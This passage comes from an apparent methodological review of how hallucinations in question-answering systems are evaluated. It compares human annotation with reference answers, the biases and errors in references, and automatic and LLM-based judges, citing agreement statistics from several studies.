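| Split among five annotators | Without a reference | With a reference | Largest share of marks that can be right |
|---|---|---|---|
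| 5–0 | 16.43% | 55.25% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 38.57% | 30.11% | 80% |
| 3–2 | 45.00% | 14.64% | 60% |

The last column relates agreement to accuracy. When annotators split 3–2, at least two of them are wrong, whichever side is correct. Even if the majority had been right about every answer, the average accuracy of the marks made without a reference could not have exceeded 0.1643 × 100% + 0.3857 × 80% + 0.4500 × 60%, or about 74%, so at least a quarter of those marks were wrong. With a reference, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 88%.

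The calculation shows only that the reference raised the maximum possible accuracy. Muller and colleagues did not compare the annotators' marks with an expert's, so the experiment doesn't show that accuracy rose. For example, five annotators who trusted a reference with the wrong birth date would agree perfectly and all be wrong. A direct test would give annotators a mix of answers known to be true or false, and count how many of each they rejected with and without a reference.

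The experiment also covered only one system in one language, and its annotators may have been better than those in the other languages. All workers needed a 95% approval rate and 500 approved tasks. For English, the researchers could also restrict the work to people Amazon had identified as consistently good, but that restriction left too few workers in the other four languages.

Agreement varies widely with the material, so the figure of 0.507 doesn't apply to other evaluations. In *SAGE* (2025), a study of automatic judges that can search the web, human annotators checked answers to AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. They agreed on 97.0% to 98.3% of the 300 answers from each of three models, with kappas of 0.953 to 0.976. By comparison, Muller and colleagues' annotators disagreed often, even with a reference. The increase from 0.139 to 0.507 is more informative than the final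 level because it comes from the same system's answers under two conditions.

### Does a reference beat a source document?

Muller and colleagues make the stronger claim in their introduction that reference answers "dramatically speed-up annotations" and improve agreement compared with the standard approach of giving annotators source documents. Their experiment compares marking with a reference answer to marking without one, so it doesn't isolate the advantage over a source document.

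They give no timing comparison, and the nearest figures are the estimates they used to set pay. Workers who checked a new reference against its passage were expected to complete 1.6 checks a minute, or one every 37.5 seconds, compared with 24 seconds for marking a generated answer against a reference. But the checkers had to judge three properties and the markers only one, so the longer time could come from reading the passage, from making two extra judgements, or from both. Reading one sentence plausibly takes less time than reading a passage, but a reduction from 37.5 to 24 seconds would not be large.

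Source documents can help considerably on their own. In *ANAH*, Ji, Gu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to label hallucinations and then removed the source document. On topics absent from the training data, their best model's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 59.5%. The researchers had trained these models to use documents, so the loss for a person could be smaller or larger. Unlike the experiment with people, this one measured accuracy and not only agreement.

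### Does a reference bias the annotator?

Agreement could also rise because annotators reject answers merely for being worded differently from the reference, which would not mean that they judge the facts any better. If the reference reads "Gregory of Tours was born on November 30, 538," an annotator might accept "Gregory of Tours was born on November 30, 583" because it looks almost identical, or reject "The bishop came into the world in late autumn of 538" because it looks so different. Only the first mistake lets a hallucination through, but both distort the system's score.

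Machine translation researchers have argued for years about whether annotators should judge a translation against the original sentence, which requires knowing both languages, or against a human translation, which requires only one. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, gave 20 English speakers the same 100 machine translations from Chinese. The annotators worked in four groups of five, each with a different professional translation as its reference. They scored how much of the reference's meaning each machine translation expressed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all).

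The groups scored identical machine translations, but their average scores ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. One translation read "But all this is beyond the control of you." Annotators whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control" gave it 3.4 on average, while those whose reference was "However, you cannot choose yourself" gave it 2.0. Pairs of annotators also agreed slightly more when they shared a reference, with an average kappa of 0.197 compared with 0.163. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that references strongly bias annotators. However, they chose sentences for which the machine translation's similarity to the four references varied most, so the effect may be smaller on ordinary sentences.

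A year later, Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the data in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* and rejected that conclusion. They found that several errors in the original study's calculations had made its confidence intervals too narrow. The corrected intervals for the two kappas overlapped.

They also argued that the difference in average scores could be due to the annotators and not the references, because individuals who shared the same reference differed by as much as 0.97 points, while the gap between the highest and lowest group was 0.76. This argument is weaker than it looks because each group's score averages five people, which should cancel out much of the difference between individuals. A gap of 0.76 between averages is therefore harder to attribute to chance than a gap of 0.97 between two people.

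The new experiment by Ma and colleagues is better evidence. Professional translators corrected each machine translation without seeing any reference, changing only what was wrong. Crowdworkers then scored the uncorrected translation twice, once against an ordinary reference and once against its own corrected version. The corrected version keeps all the acceptable wording, so crowdworkers who compare against it shouldn't penalise a good translation for being worded differently. If ordinary references biased the crowdworkers, the two sets of scores would differ.

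The scores matched closely, with correlations of 0.885 for the 100 Chinese-to-English translations and 0.854 for 70 English-to-Spanish ones. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell in perfect proportion.) Scores from BLEU, an automatic measure that counts matching word sequences, had correlations of only 0.399 and 0.588 with the same human scores. One Chinese-to-English translation received an unexpectedly low score against its ordinary reference because the reference contained a mistake. These results suggest that people can usually disregard differences in wording that mislead measures like BLEU. However, the researchers standardised the scores and combined at least 15 judgements for each translation, so the results would not reveal a tendency to mark everything down slightly or the bias of a single annotator. With only three votes per answer, individual bias has more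 influence.

Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Translation Human Evaluation*, revisited the question with a larger dataset. For each of two language pairs, linguists scored nine systems' translations of 603 sentences from TED talks, both against the original sentence and against a reference translation. The researchers compared these scores with how much professional translators corrected the output. Scores based on the original sentence matched the corrections considerably better than scores based on a reference, and the researchers concluded that reference bias affects people as well as automatic measures. The translators had also worked from the original sentence, which may account for part of the closer match.

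The same study shows how much harmless variation an annotator has to ignore. For the Dutch-to-German systems, correcting a machine translation took a number of edits equal to 30.0% of the text's length, while turning it into an independently written reference took 66.1%. More than half of the difference from the reference was therefore acceptable variation.

The dispute suggests where to expect the bias in question answering but doesn't settle how strong it is. Fomicheva and Specia recommended judging translations against the original, except in tasks with only a limited number of acceptable translations. A question about a date of birth is close to that exception because every correct answer must contain the same date, whereas two good explanations of how a water pump works may have few words in common. A reference is therefore safest for short factual questions, where a false detail is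 also easiest to spot.

### Matching each sentence to its source

A single vote on a whole answer doesn't identify which part is false. To find out, Ji and colleagues divided each answer into sentences and matched every sentence to a fragment of a source document. In one example, a model had described Omar Khayyam's contributions to mathematics in four sentences. Annotators dealt with them as follows:

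- The document supported the statement that Khayyam was a mathematician and poet known for algebra and geometry, so the sentence contained no hallucination.
- The model credited Khayyam with a "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle". The document lists a work on dividing a quadrant of a circle, so annotators labelled the sentence contradictory and corrected the title.
- The model mentioned contributions to the decimal system. The document contains nothing about these, so the sentence was unverifiable and annotators removed the claim.
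- "I hope my reply is helpful" states no fact and needed no check.

This method measures faithfulness to the document and distinguishes statements the document contradicts from those it merely fails to support. Annotators can't reliably make that distinction using a reference answer, because it contains only what its writer chose to include.

The extra detail takes far more work. Ji and colleagues put the typical time at 20 minutes per answer for each annotator, 50 times the 24 seconds that Muller and colleagues allowed for a vote. The answers Ji and colleagues used averaged nearly three sentences, so the ratio per sentence is about 18. To save time, they had GPT-4 label each sentence first, then had people check and correct the labels. This produced about 12,000 labelled sentences from 4,400 answers in English and Chinese.

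GPT-4's label matched the final human label in 87.0% of cases overall, but in only 75.7% of cases for unverifiable statements. The human annotators could see GPT-4's labels, which may have made them more likely to agree. This is the same concern as reference bias, except that the possible influence is GPT-4's label instead of a reference answer.

Labeling each sentence also reveals patterns that a single vote would hide. In the English answers, 58.5% of sentences contained a hallucination if an earlier sentence had one, compared with 14.6% if none did. This fits the earlier evidence that models build on their own mistakes. But the answers came from two models, one of which had a source document and made far fewer errors, so an early hallucination may partly be a sign that the weaker model wrote the answer.

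### Rewriting the answer

An annotator can correct an answer instead of marking its false parts. Liu, Chen and colleagues tried this with 150 Chinese answers from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset of model-written answers that contain hallucinations. Up to six annotators had already highlighted the false parts of each answer. Four people then rewrote each answer to make it true, and a word processor recorded every deletion and insertion. The researchers counted deleted text as hallucinated.

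They expected rewriting to hold people's attention better than highlighting, and the results fit that expectation.

| | Highlighting | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer that at least half the annotators marked as false | 195.10 | 269.18 |
| Tokens per answer that all annotators marked as false | 30.20 | 156.75 |
| Average agreement per token | 0.462 | 0.756 |

The comparison is less clear because the two groups differed in several ways. The highlighters could consult only Wikipedia, while the rewriters had Google or GPT-4o. Unanimity is also easier to reach among four people than among six. The agreement figures are not corrected for chance, so they can't be compared with Muller and colleagues' kappa of 0.507. Two people who tossed a coin for every token would agree half the time, so the 0.462 for highlighting is surprisingly low, which suggests that the measure may not work the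 same way on both datasets.

More deleted text also doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators found more errors. One answer named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added that it had won the Palme d'Or, the top prize at the Cannes festival. The annotator replaced the title with *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. That sentence was true of the original film but no longer made sense after the correction. Liu and colleagues count all the deleted text as hallucination, although the answer made only one mistake, naming the wrong film.

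Rewriting an answer so that it is true is like producing the corrected translations that Ma and colleagues used. The corrected answer keeps as much of the original wording as possible, which reduces the risk of penalising harmless differences. However, the annotator still has to find out what is true first. Unlike a reference answer, a correction cannot be reused for a new system's answers, because it fits only the answer it came from.

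The published times give a rough estimate of how long each method would take on 20,000 answers, the number in Muller and colleagues' evaluation. Three votes on each answer would take 400 hours at 24 seconds a vote, and writing and checking the references would add about 345 hours. Having one person rewrite each answer would take nearly 1,400 hours at the speed of Liu and colleagues' participants. Matching every answer to source fragments would take about 2,400 hours if the answers were one sentence long, and about 6,700 if they were as long as those in ANAH.

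## Which errors does a reference answer miss or wrongly flag?

A reference answer only helps an annotator check the claims it covers. If the reference gives 30 November 538 as the birth date of Gregory of Tours and the system answers 1535, the annotator can reject that answer immediately. If the system adds that Gregory came from a family of senators, the reference neither supports nor contradicts that claim, so the annotator has to decide how to treat it. Many marking errors come from that decision, and others come from references that are incomplete, out of date or wrong.

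### Two marking rules

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) sets out two rules that evaluators often confuse. Both treat an answer as a set of claims and flag the whole answer as a hallucination if any claim fails.

- **Support rule:** flag the answer if it contains a claim that the reference doesn't support.
- **Truth rule:** flag the answer if it contains a claim that the reference contradicts, or a specific claim, such as a name, date or number, that is false.

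In symbols, R ⊨ c means that the reference R gives enough evidence for claim c, R ⊭ c means that it doesn't, and R ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts c:

support rule: flag if, for some claim c, R ⊭ c

truth rule: flag if, for some claim c, R ⊨ ¬c, or c is specific and false

The paper's example is the question "What is the capital of France?" with the reference answer "Paris". The paper gives verdicts under the truth rule, and the verdicts under the support rule follow from the definition.

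| Answer | Support rule | Truth rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Lyon." | Flag | Flag |
| "Paris, founded in 1887." | Flag | Flag, after an outside check |
| "Paris, the capital of France." | Flag | Pass |
| "I am not sure." | Pass | Pass |

The true detail added in the third row is minor, because the question already implies it. "Paris, on the Seine" would be a clearer example.

The support rule flags "founded in 1887", but it would also flag a correct founding date. An annotator whose reference answer is just "Paris" can't tell a false addition from a true one, so they must either flag both or pass both. The truth rule distinguishes them only because it lets the annotator check other sources.

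"I am not sure" passes both rules because it makes no factual claim, but it doesn't answer the question. Muller and colleagues asked annotators whether each answer was correct, and presumably few would have voted for this one. A system can therefore achieve a low hallucination rate just by often declining to answer.

### Details outside a short reference

The English references that Muller and colleagues collected average only 64 characters, so even a short answer can go beyond them.

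*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) includes a real example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. The question was who governed the Indian state of Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949, and the reference was "Sri Prakasa". A model gave that name but added that he served until 27 May 1950. Either the question or the model has the wrong year, and an annotator can't tell which from a reference that contains only a name. An annotator who checks only the name will pass the answer even if the added date is false. Haas and colleagues class the answer as correct, but OpenAI's original marking software for SimpleQA gave conflicting marks when they ran it on the answer repeatedly.

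False details next to a correct main answer seem to be common. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) found factual errors in 61 of 94 model-written answers, but concluded that the core of the answers was mostly correct and the mistakes tended to be in the details. The models are now old, so the rate will have changed, but a short reference answer would still miss errors of this kind.

In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) had experts mark 4,000 answers to Arabic questions on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. An answer that got the main point right still counted as hallucinated if it included a wrong date, quotation or supporting explanation. The experts flagged 1,789 answers and located 2,419 separate errors. In geography, 475 answers contained 806 errors, about 1.7 each, so a single mark per answer can hide several mistakes. These totals include answers that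 were wrong outright, so they don't measure how many errors a short reference would miss.

The support rule avoids this problem but flags true details that the reference doesn't cover. When Valjakka and colleagues had a language model apply the rule, it wrongly flagged 52.9% of true answers, but only 23.2% after the added details were deleted. GenQA answers are especially likely to be wrongly flagged because they are full sentences, while many question sets have references of one or two words. Still, the rule is quick to apply, needs no research, and never passes a false detail that the reference doesn't cover. If a person will check the answers properly afterwards, wrongly flagging a true answer may do less harm than passing a false one.

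### Questions with several right answers

A correct reference can also mislead. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a question that asks for an American actress known for her work in a film in which she also acted. The reference is Lindsay Lohan, but Barbra Streisand and Angelina Jolie also fit. A mismatch with the reference exposes the wrong birth date for Gregory, but here it leads an annotator to reject "Barbra Streisand", a correct answer.

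Some questions don't identify their subject. "What does George Wilson do for a living?" could refer to a character in *The Great Gatsby*, a neighbour in the comic strip *Dennis the Menace* or one of several athletes. Numerical answers can also be hard to grade. A question in SimpleQA asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913, and the reference answer is 200. One model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. Whether that is wrong depends on how much precision the question requires.

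In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) counted faulty questions and reference answers in random samples from three sets of questions about supplied passages. They removed questions that were badly written or had too many acceptable answers to list, and corrected wrong reference answers.

| Question set | Questions sampled | Removed as flawed or too open | Reference wrong |
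|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 | 250 | 66 | 6 |
| HotpotQA | 250 | 86 | 4 |
| DROP | 250 | 41 | 6 |

Altogether, the researchers removed 26% of the questions but found a wrong reference for only 2%. In these sets, a question with no single right answer is therefore far more likely to mislead an annotator than a false reference is. Some of the removed questions made no sense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a worker had made by changing "is" to "isn't". The counts are minimums because the researchers inspected only questions that at least one model got wrong, so they would miss a faulty reference if every model agreed with it.

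### References that go out of date

SelfAware, a question set from 2023, includes the question "Which country has the most people?" The reference answer is China, but India has since overtaken it, so an annotator who trusts the reference will wrongly reject "India."

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for outdated reference answers in five well-known sets. They used a language model to pick out questions whose answers can change, then searched the web in July 2025 for the current answers. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

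| Question set | Questions whose answer can change | Of these, reference outdated | Outdated share of whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

Outdated references are common among questions about changing facts but affect less than a tenth of each set. Even these figures may be too high, because a wrong search result can make a good reference look outdated, and about 10% of the 105 search results the researchers checked by hand were wrong. The BoolQ figure is particularly hard to believe, because the search results matched the reference only 36% of the time, and a coin toss would match it half the time on yes-or-no questions.

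Jiang and colleagues also measured how often a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the reference was outdated. This happened to GPT-4o-mini on 17% to 24% of the questions with changing answers, which lowered its accuracy on a whole question set by 0.4 to 4.5 percentage points. The 24% figure, from Natural Questions, is doubtful because it almost equals the share of outdated references there. The model would have had to know nearly every answer that had changed, yet it got only 37% of the time-sensitive questions right overall. Some of the automatic comparisons between answers were probably wrong.

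### References that are wrong

When a reference is wrong, annotators reject the true answer and accept a false one that matches the reference. Muller and colleagues print three sample references, and two of them look wrong.

One reference answer to a Japanese question about the number of deaths in the Battle of Stones River, an American Civil War battle, is "23,515 people were killed in the river in the Battle of Stones River." The battle was named after the river, but the soldiers did not die in it. The number is an estimate of total casualties, including the wounded and missing, and roughly 3,000 soldiers died. A system that answered "about 3,000" would probably be marked wrong.

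The other, in Russian, gives 1645 as the end of the English Revolution, "also known as the English Civil War". The first civil war ended in 1646 and the last in 1651. The mistake was already in TyDiQA, the question set that Muller and colleagues extended, which had "1645" as its short answer. At least three of five checkers approved each reference. Three samples can't establish an error rate, but they show that the checks let serious mistakes through.

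*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in older test sets reappeared in newer ones built from them, sometimes in many variants, because the later developers had assumed the original answers were correct.

The highest error rates come from question sets built on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts about people, places and things. Zhang and colleagues checked over 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 such sets by hand and judged an average of 57% correct. WebQSP, one of the two most used sets, was 52% correct in a sample of 100. One of its questions asks where Andy Murray started playing tennis, and the reference answer is "2005". The sets ranged from 20% to nearly 99% correct, and most samples had only 60 questions. References that people write from a passage should be more accurate, so the 57% is not an estimate for other kinds of dataset.

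SimpleQA Verified offers a more relevant figure for ordinary factual questions. Haas and colleagues compared the references for 1,218 SimpleQA questions with their cited sources and with the results of search-assisted models. They removed 101 questions that were clearly ambiguous or had conflicting answers, and another 44 because the sources gave numbers more than 5% away from the reference, for a total of 12%. The rate for SimpleQA as a whole is probably lower, because the researchers had earlier favored questions that leading models got wrong, and models tend to be marked wrong when the reference is bad.

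Their next step shows how much marking alone can change a score. They replaced exact numbers with acceptable ranges, so that an answer for the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, could fall anywhere from 33.7586 to 33.8022. The 1,073 questions stayed the same, but the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5% to 58.4%. (The score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those the model attempted.)

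A reference answer may still be right when several models disagree with it, though their agreement with each other is a useful reason to recheck it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined 998 cases from cybersecurity questions in which at least half the models chose the same answer and it differed from the reference. A mostly automated check found the reference right in 653 cases and wrong in 238. In another 16 cases both answers were wrong, and the remaining 91 were unclear.

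### Long answers that the reference covers only in part

The longer the answer, the more a writer has to choose what to include. *CLAPNQ* (Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues, 2025) contains questions that typically take two or three sentences to answer. For one of them, "what is the story of call of duty zombie", the source passage describes the video game *Call of Duty: Black Ops III*, and the reference answer mentions the setting in 2065, a world facing climate change and new technologies, and two modes with zombies.

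Suppose a system answers that the game follows a group of soldiers 40 years after the events of *Black Ops II*. The passage supports both details, and they are arguably closer to a "story" than a list of game modes is, but the reference contains neither. The support rule would flag this answer and the truth rule would pass it. The truth rule would also pass an answer that never mentions zombies, because neither rule penalises omissions. An annotator therefore has to judge a long answer's completeness separately, and the reference is only one person's idea of a complete answer. CLAPNQ's references average 57 words and its passages 156, so a system could truthfully say much that the reference leaves out.

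### Correct answers without support

Better references can at least partly fix all the failures described so far. But even a perfect reference can't show whether the retrieved text supports a correct answer.

Suppose a system must name the most populous country. The up-to-date reference answer is India, but the retriever has found only an old page that lists China.

| Answer and where it came from | Marked against the reference | Marked against the retrieved page |
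|---|---|---|
| "India", from the model's training | Correct | Unsupported |
| "China", from the page | Incorrect | Supported |

The answer "India" gets full marks even though the generator ignored its documents and may have guessed. This is a realistic possibility, since Muller and colleagues' closed-book model reached 21.0% accuracy without any retrieved text. The source makes no difference to the person who asked, but a developer who sees only the marks may believe that retrieval is working, when the system will fail on questions its training doesn't cover.

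Checking answers against the source passage exposes those that are useful but not fully supported. In *HAGRID* (Kamalloo, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), annotators judged whether GPT-3.5's answers were useful and, separately, whether the passages they cited supported them. In the smaller of the dataset's two parts, only 139 answers (10%) were not useful, but 331 of the 1,157 checked for support (29%) failed. At least 192 answers, or 17% of those checked, were therefore useful but not fully supported. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because one useful sentence made an answer useful and one unsupported sentence made it unsupported.

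The method is also expensive. Kamalloo and colleagues found that judging support took three to five times as long as judging usefulness, because annotators had to read every cited passage carefully, and their budget didn't cover all the answers.

Its main weakness is that it accepts errors in the source, as the "China" row shows. Jiang and colleagues found evidence of this with BoolQ, which supplies a passage with each question. One model with 7 billion parameters matched the current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than it matched the old references when it answered without the passages, and 12.2 points less often when it had them. The passages apparently led the model to give outdated answers, and an annotator who checked those answers against the passages would have approved them.

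A current, independently checked reference would catch these errors, but one written from the same old passage would not, because the answer, the passage and the reference would all agree. Since the two kinds of marking catch different failures, an evaluation has to use both to measure whether answers are true and whether retrieval produced them.

### How far the remedies go

Vendrow and colleagues replaced single reference answers with lists of acceptable answers, and added any valid answer that a model gave. For example, a HotpotQA question with the reference "Salma Hayek Pinault" now also accepts "Salma Hayek". This works well for names, dates and numbers, but a new system can always give a valid answer that is unlisted.

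No list of acceptable answers is long enough for an open question, which is why Vendrow and colleagues removed so many open questions. Bekhouche and colleagues likewise revised or removed questions with several defensible answers. The remaining questions are easier to mark fairly, but references already worked best for them. GenQA is also supposed to handle explanations and descriptions, and an evaluation that leaves them out doesn't show how often the system gets them wrong.

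**References written from the passage.** For CLAPNQ, seven trained annotators read each question with its passage, ticked the relevant sentences and wrote a concise reference answer from them. If the ticked sentences were not consecutive, a second annotator reviewed the answer and could change it. Each round took about five minutes. The dataset keeps the passage and the ticked sentences, so an annotator who meets a detail missing from the reference, such as the soldiers in *Black Ops III*, can look for it in the passage.

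CLAPNQ also includes 2,391 questions that the supplied passage doesn't answer. If a generator answers one of these anyway, it must have gone beyond the passage, so these questions catch some of the cases that ordinary references miss. But they don't show whether an answer to one of the other 2,555 questions came from the passage or from memory.

Each CLAPNQ reference answer is based on a single Wikipedia passage and inherits any mistakes in it. Some questions have two references, but the second annotator started from the first one's answer, so the two aren't independent. The agreement score of 0.67 measures how much the wording of different versions overlaps, and isn't comparable with a kappa.

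For *CRAG* (2024), another test set for retrieval systems, two people searched for evidence on the reference answer to each web question, and a more experienced auditor settled their disagreements. The auditors also rechecked references that simple question-answering systems had disagreed with. These checks are stronger than comparing a reference with the passage it came from, because they can uncover errors in the passage.

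Reference answers are easiest to update when the facts are in a database. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) stores a database query with each question. Rerunning the queries on a new copy of Wikidata, the database behind many of Wikipedia's fact boxes, identifies outdated references. A full-sentence answer about what sturgeons eat has no such query, so a person would have to recheck it.

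Valjakka and colleagues marked 900 answers under the truth rule. For each one, the annotator read the question, picked out the specific claims in the answer and compared them with the reference. If the reference contradicted a claim, the answer failed. If the reference didn't settle a claim, the annotator looked it up on Wikipedia or the wider web, and the answer failed if the claim was false. Annotators could use AI tools for help but not as the only basis for a decision.

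This is the only remedy here that deals with both kinds of unmentioned detail, since it rejects "founded in 1887" and accepts "on the Seine". It can also produce consistent marks. Two annotators who independently marked the same 300 answers agreed on 90.3% of them (kappa 0.808). Agreement was lowest on questions about common misconceptions (kappa 0.690). But any answer that contradicts the reference is still marked wrong, so a true answer can fail if the reference is wrong or outdated. The procedure also doesn't check the retrieved text, so a correct guess still passes.

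The outside search removes much of the speed advantage of using references. Valjakka and colleagues didn't record how often annotators needed one, but *Factcheck-Bench* gives some idea of the work involved. Its annotators had no reference answers and started with evidence collected by software. That evidence was enough for 439 of 661 claims. The other 222 required a manual search, and 30 claims remained undecided afterwards.

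## Can software mark answers against a reference as well as people?

Muller and colleagues needed about 60,000 human votes to mark 20,000 answers. Software can compare answers with references far more cheaply. The best language models now mark almost as consistently as people if the answers are short and the instructions define an error precisely. Older methods, which mostly compare wording, are much less reliable.

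### Counting shared words

ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries, starts from the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Dividing its length by the number of words in the answer gives the precision, P. Dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives the recall, R. The score combines the two:

ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

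Here are the scores of two answers against the reference "Isaac Newton died in 1727":

| Answer | Shared words | P | R | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Isaac Newton died in 1772" (false) | 4 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| "It was 1727" (true) | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 0.25 |

The false answer scores more than three times as high, because ROUGE-L gives every word the same weight and only one word is wrong. This affects published results. Valjakka and colleagues list several tests of hallucination detectors that count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score passes 0.3 or 0.5. Either cut-off would accept the false answer, 1772, and reject the correct one, "It was 1727".

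Muller and colleagues compared ROUGE-L and BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, with human votes on their multilingual generator's answers. On a scale where 100% means that two measures put the answers in the same order and 0% means no relation, the correlations for individual answers ranged from 5.3% to 24.5% for ROUGE-L and from 5.9% to 21.2% for BLEU. BLEU's ranking of the five whole systems also correlated negatively with the human ranking in three of the five languages. Five systems are too few for a precise figure, but a reliable measure should not produce negative correlations that often.

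In their Arabic results, the system that returned a sentence from Wikipedia and the Arabic-only generator were almost equally accurate (68.0% and 68.4%), but the generator had a much higher BLEU score (17.2, compared with 5.9). The generator had learned from human-written answers and the references were also human-written, so its higher score probably reflects a similar style.

Later measures use language models to compare meaning. BERTScore represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on its context, then matches words with similar representations. BLEURT is a model trained to predict human ratings. *Knowledge Transfer from Answer Ranking to Answer Generation* (Gabburo, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues, 2022) compared both with human marks for eight question-answering systems, with five crowdworkers marking each answer. The correlation with human-judged accuracy was 0.447 for BERTScore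 and 0.622 for BLEURT. With only eight systems, a correlation below about 0.71 could plausibly be due to chance, so neither result shows that the measure works. BERTScore put people's sixth-ranked system second and their second-ranked system seventh. The systems were hard to rank because their accuracies were close, all between 79.3% and 85.3%.

Those results are from 2022 and are now mainly of historical interest, but Valjakka and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026. They chose the cut-offs that best fitted their own human marks, and kappa was still only 0.353 to 0.473 for ROUGE-L and 0.318 to 0.486 for BERTScore. The best cut-offs for ROUGE-L were between 0.03 and 0.07 because the references were short and the answers long. For example, a one-word reference that appears in a 40-word answer scores about 0.05. With such a low cut-off, an answer can pass if it shares a few words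 with the reference, whatever else it contains. ROUGE-L missed 195 of the 401 answers that the human annotator had marked as hallucinated.

### Testing whether the reference supports the answer

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first supports the second. To mark an answer, an evaluator enters the reference as the first text and the answer as the second, and fails the answer if the probability is below a cut-off such as 0.5. In principle this solves the Newton problem, because "died in 1727" does not support "died in 1772", even though the two phrases share most of their words.

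The method applies the support rule, so it can't distinguish a true addition from a false one. In an experiment by Valjakka and colleagues, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters missed only 6 of the 401 hallucinated answers but also flagged 468 of the 499 answers that the annotator passed. Its kappa was between 0.025 and 0.053, barely better than chance. Lowering the cut-off to 0.01 raised kappa to between 0.217 and 0.395.

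Short references probably made this worse. One question in the study is who led the Israelites after the death of Moses, and the reference is "Joshua". The entailment model receives the reference and the answer without the question, and a name alone doesn't support the claim that Joshua led anyone. Full-sentence references like those of Muller and colleagues would give the model more information, but Valjakka and colleagues did not test any. They also tested only one entailment model and do not claim that it represents the rest.

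### Giving the task to a language model

An LLM judge receives written instructions, the question, the reference and the generated answer, and returns a mark. Because it has the question, it can accept "It was 1727" as a complete answer. It can also use what it learned in training to check a detail that the reference doesn't mention, though it may be wrong. It can also apply a different definition of an error from the evaluator's.

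Valjakka and colleagues designed their experiment to study that last problem. They drew 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered every question, which gave 900 answers. One person marked them all under the truth rule. That person's kappa with a second annotator was 0.808, which is the level software has to match.

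Seven LLM judges then marked the same 900 answers with different prompts. The first prompt stated the support rule and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. The second stated the truth rule and led the judge through a series of questions:

1. Does the answer match the reference? If so, does it add anything false or contradictory?
2. If it doesn't match, does its main claim conflict with the reference?
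3. If there is no conflict, is it a refusal or an expression of uncertainty?
4. If not, does it contain a specific false detail?

The table gives each judge's kappa with the first annotator. Each cell lists the figures for Llama's, Gemma's and Mistral's answers, in that order.

| Judge | Support prompt | Truth prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306, 0.240, 0.021 | 0.779, 0.766, 0.619 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712, 0.740, 0.693 | 0.764, 0.764, 0.706 |
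| GPT-5-mini | 0.530, 0.498, 0.194 | 0.756, 0.770, 0.626 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536, 0.592, 0.389 | 0.655, 0.686, 0.601 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567, 0.463, 0.378 | 0.591, 0.623, 0.496 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313, 0.376, 0.213 | 0.483, 0.607, 0.428 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370, 0.227, 0.278 | 0.303, 0.470, 0.218 |

The prompt mattered more than the choice between the two most capable judges. With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers, including 144 of the 147 that the annotator had passed. With the truth prompt, GPT-5.4's results were close to Claude's.

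GPT-5.4 may have low figures in the first column because it followed its instructions more literally than Claude did, not because its judgement was poor. The prompt asked for one rule, but the researchers compared the marks with another. Valjakka and colleagues leave the cause open. Either way, an evaluator who uses a vague or mismatched definition can get very different marks from two equally capable judges.

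Because the two prompts differed in length and structure as well as in their definitions, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini four prompts, combining each definition with a short format and a step-by-step format. Over all 900 answers, the support rule gave kappas of 0.409 in the short format and 0.305 in the step-by-step format, while the truth rule gave 0.714 and 0.739. Most of the improvement therefore came from the definition, and a short prompt is enough if it makes clear that true information missing from the reference is not an error. Another prompt with extra rules for unusual cases brought no consistent gain.

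### From individual marks to a system's score

Developers usually want to know how often a system hallucinates and whether it hallucinates less than another. Valjakka and colleagues published counts of wrong marks, which can be used to calculate the hallucination rate each judge would have reported.

| Marked by | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 44.7% | 38.0% | 51.0% |
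| Claude Opus 4.7, truth prompt | 44.3% | 35.7% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.4, truth prompt | 47.0% | 37.7% | 58.7% |
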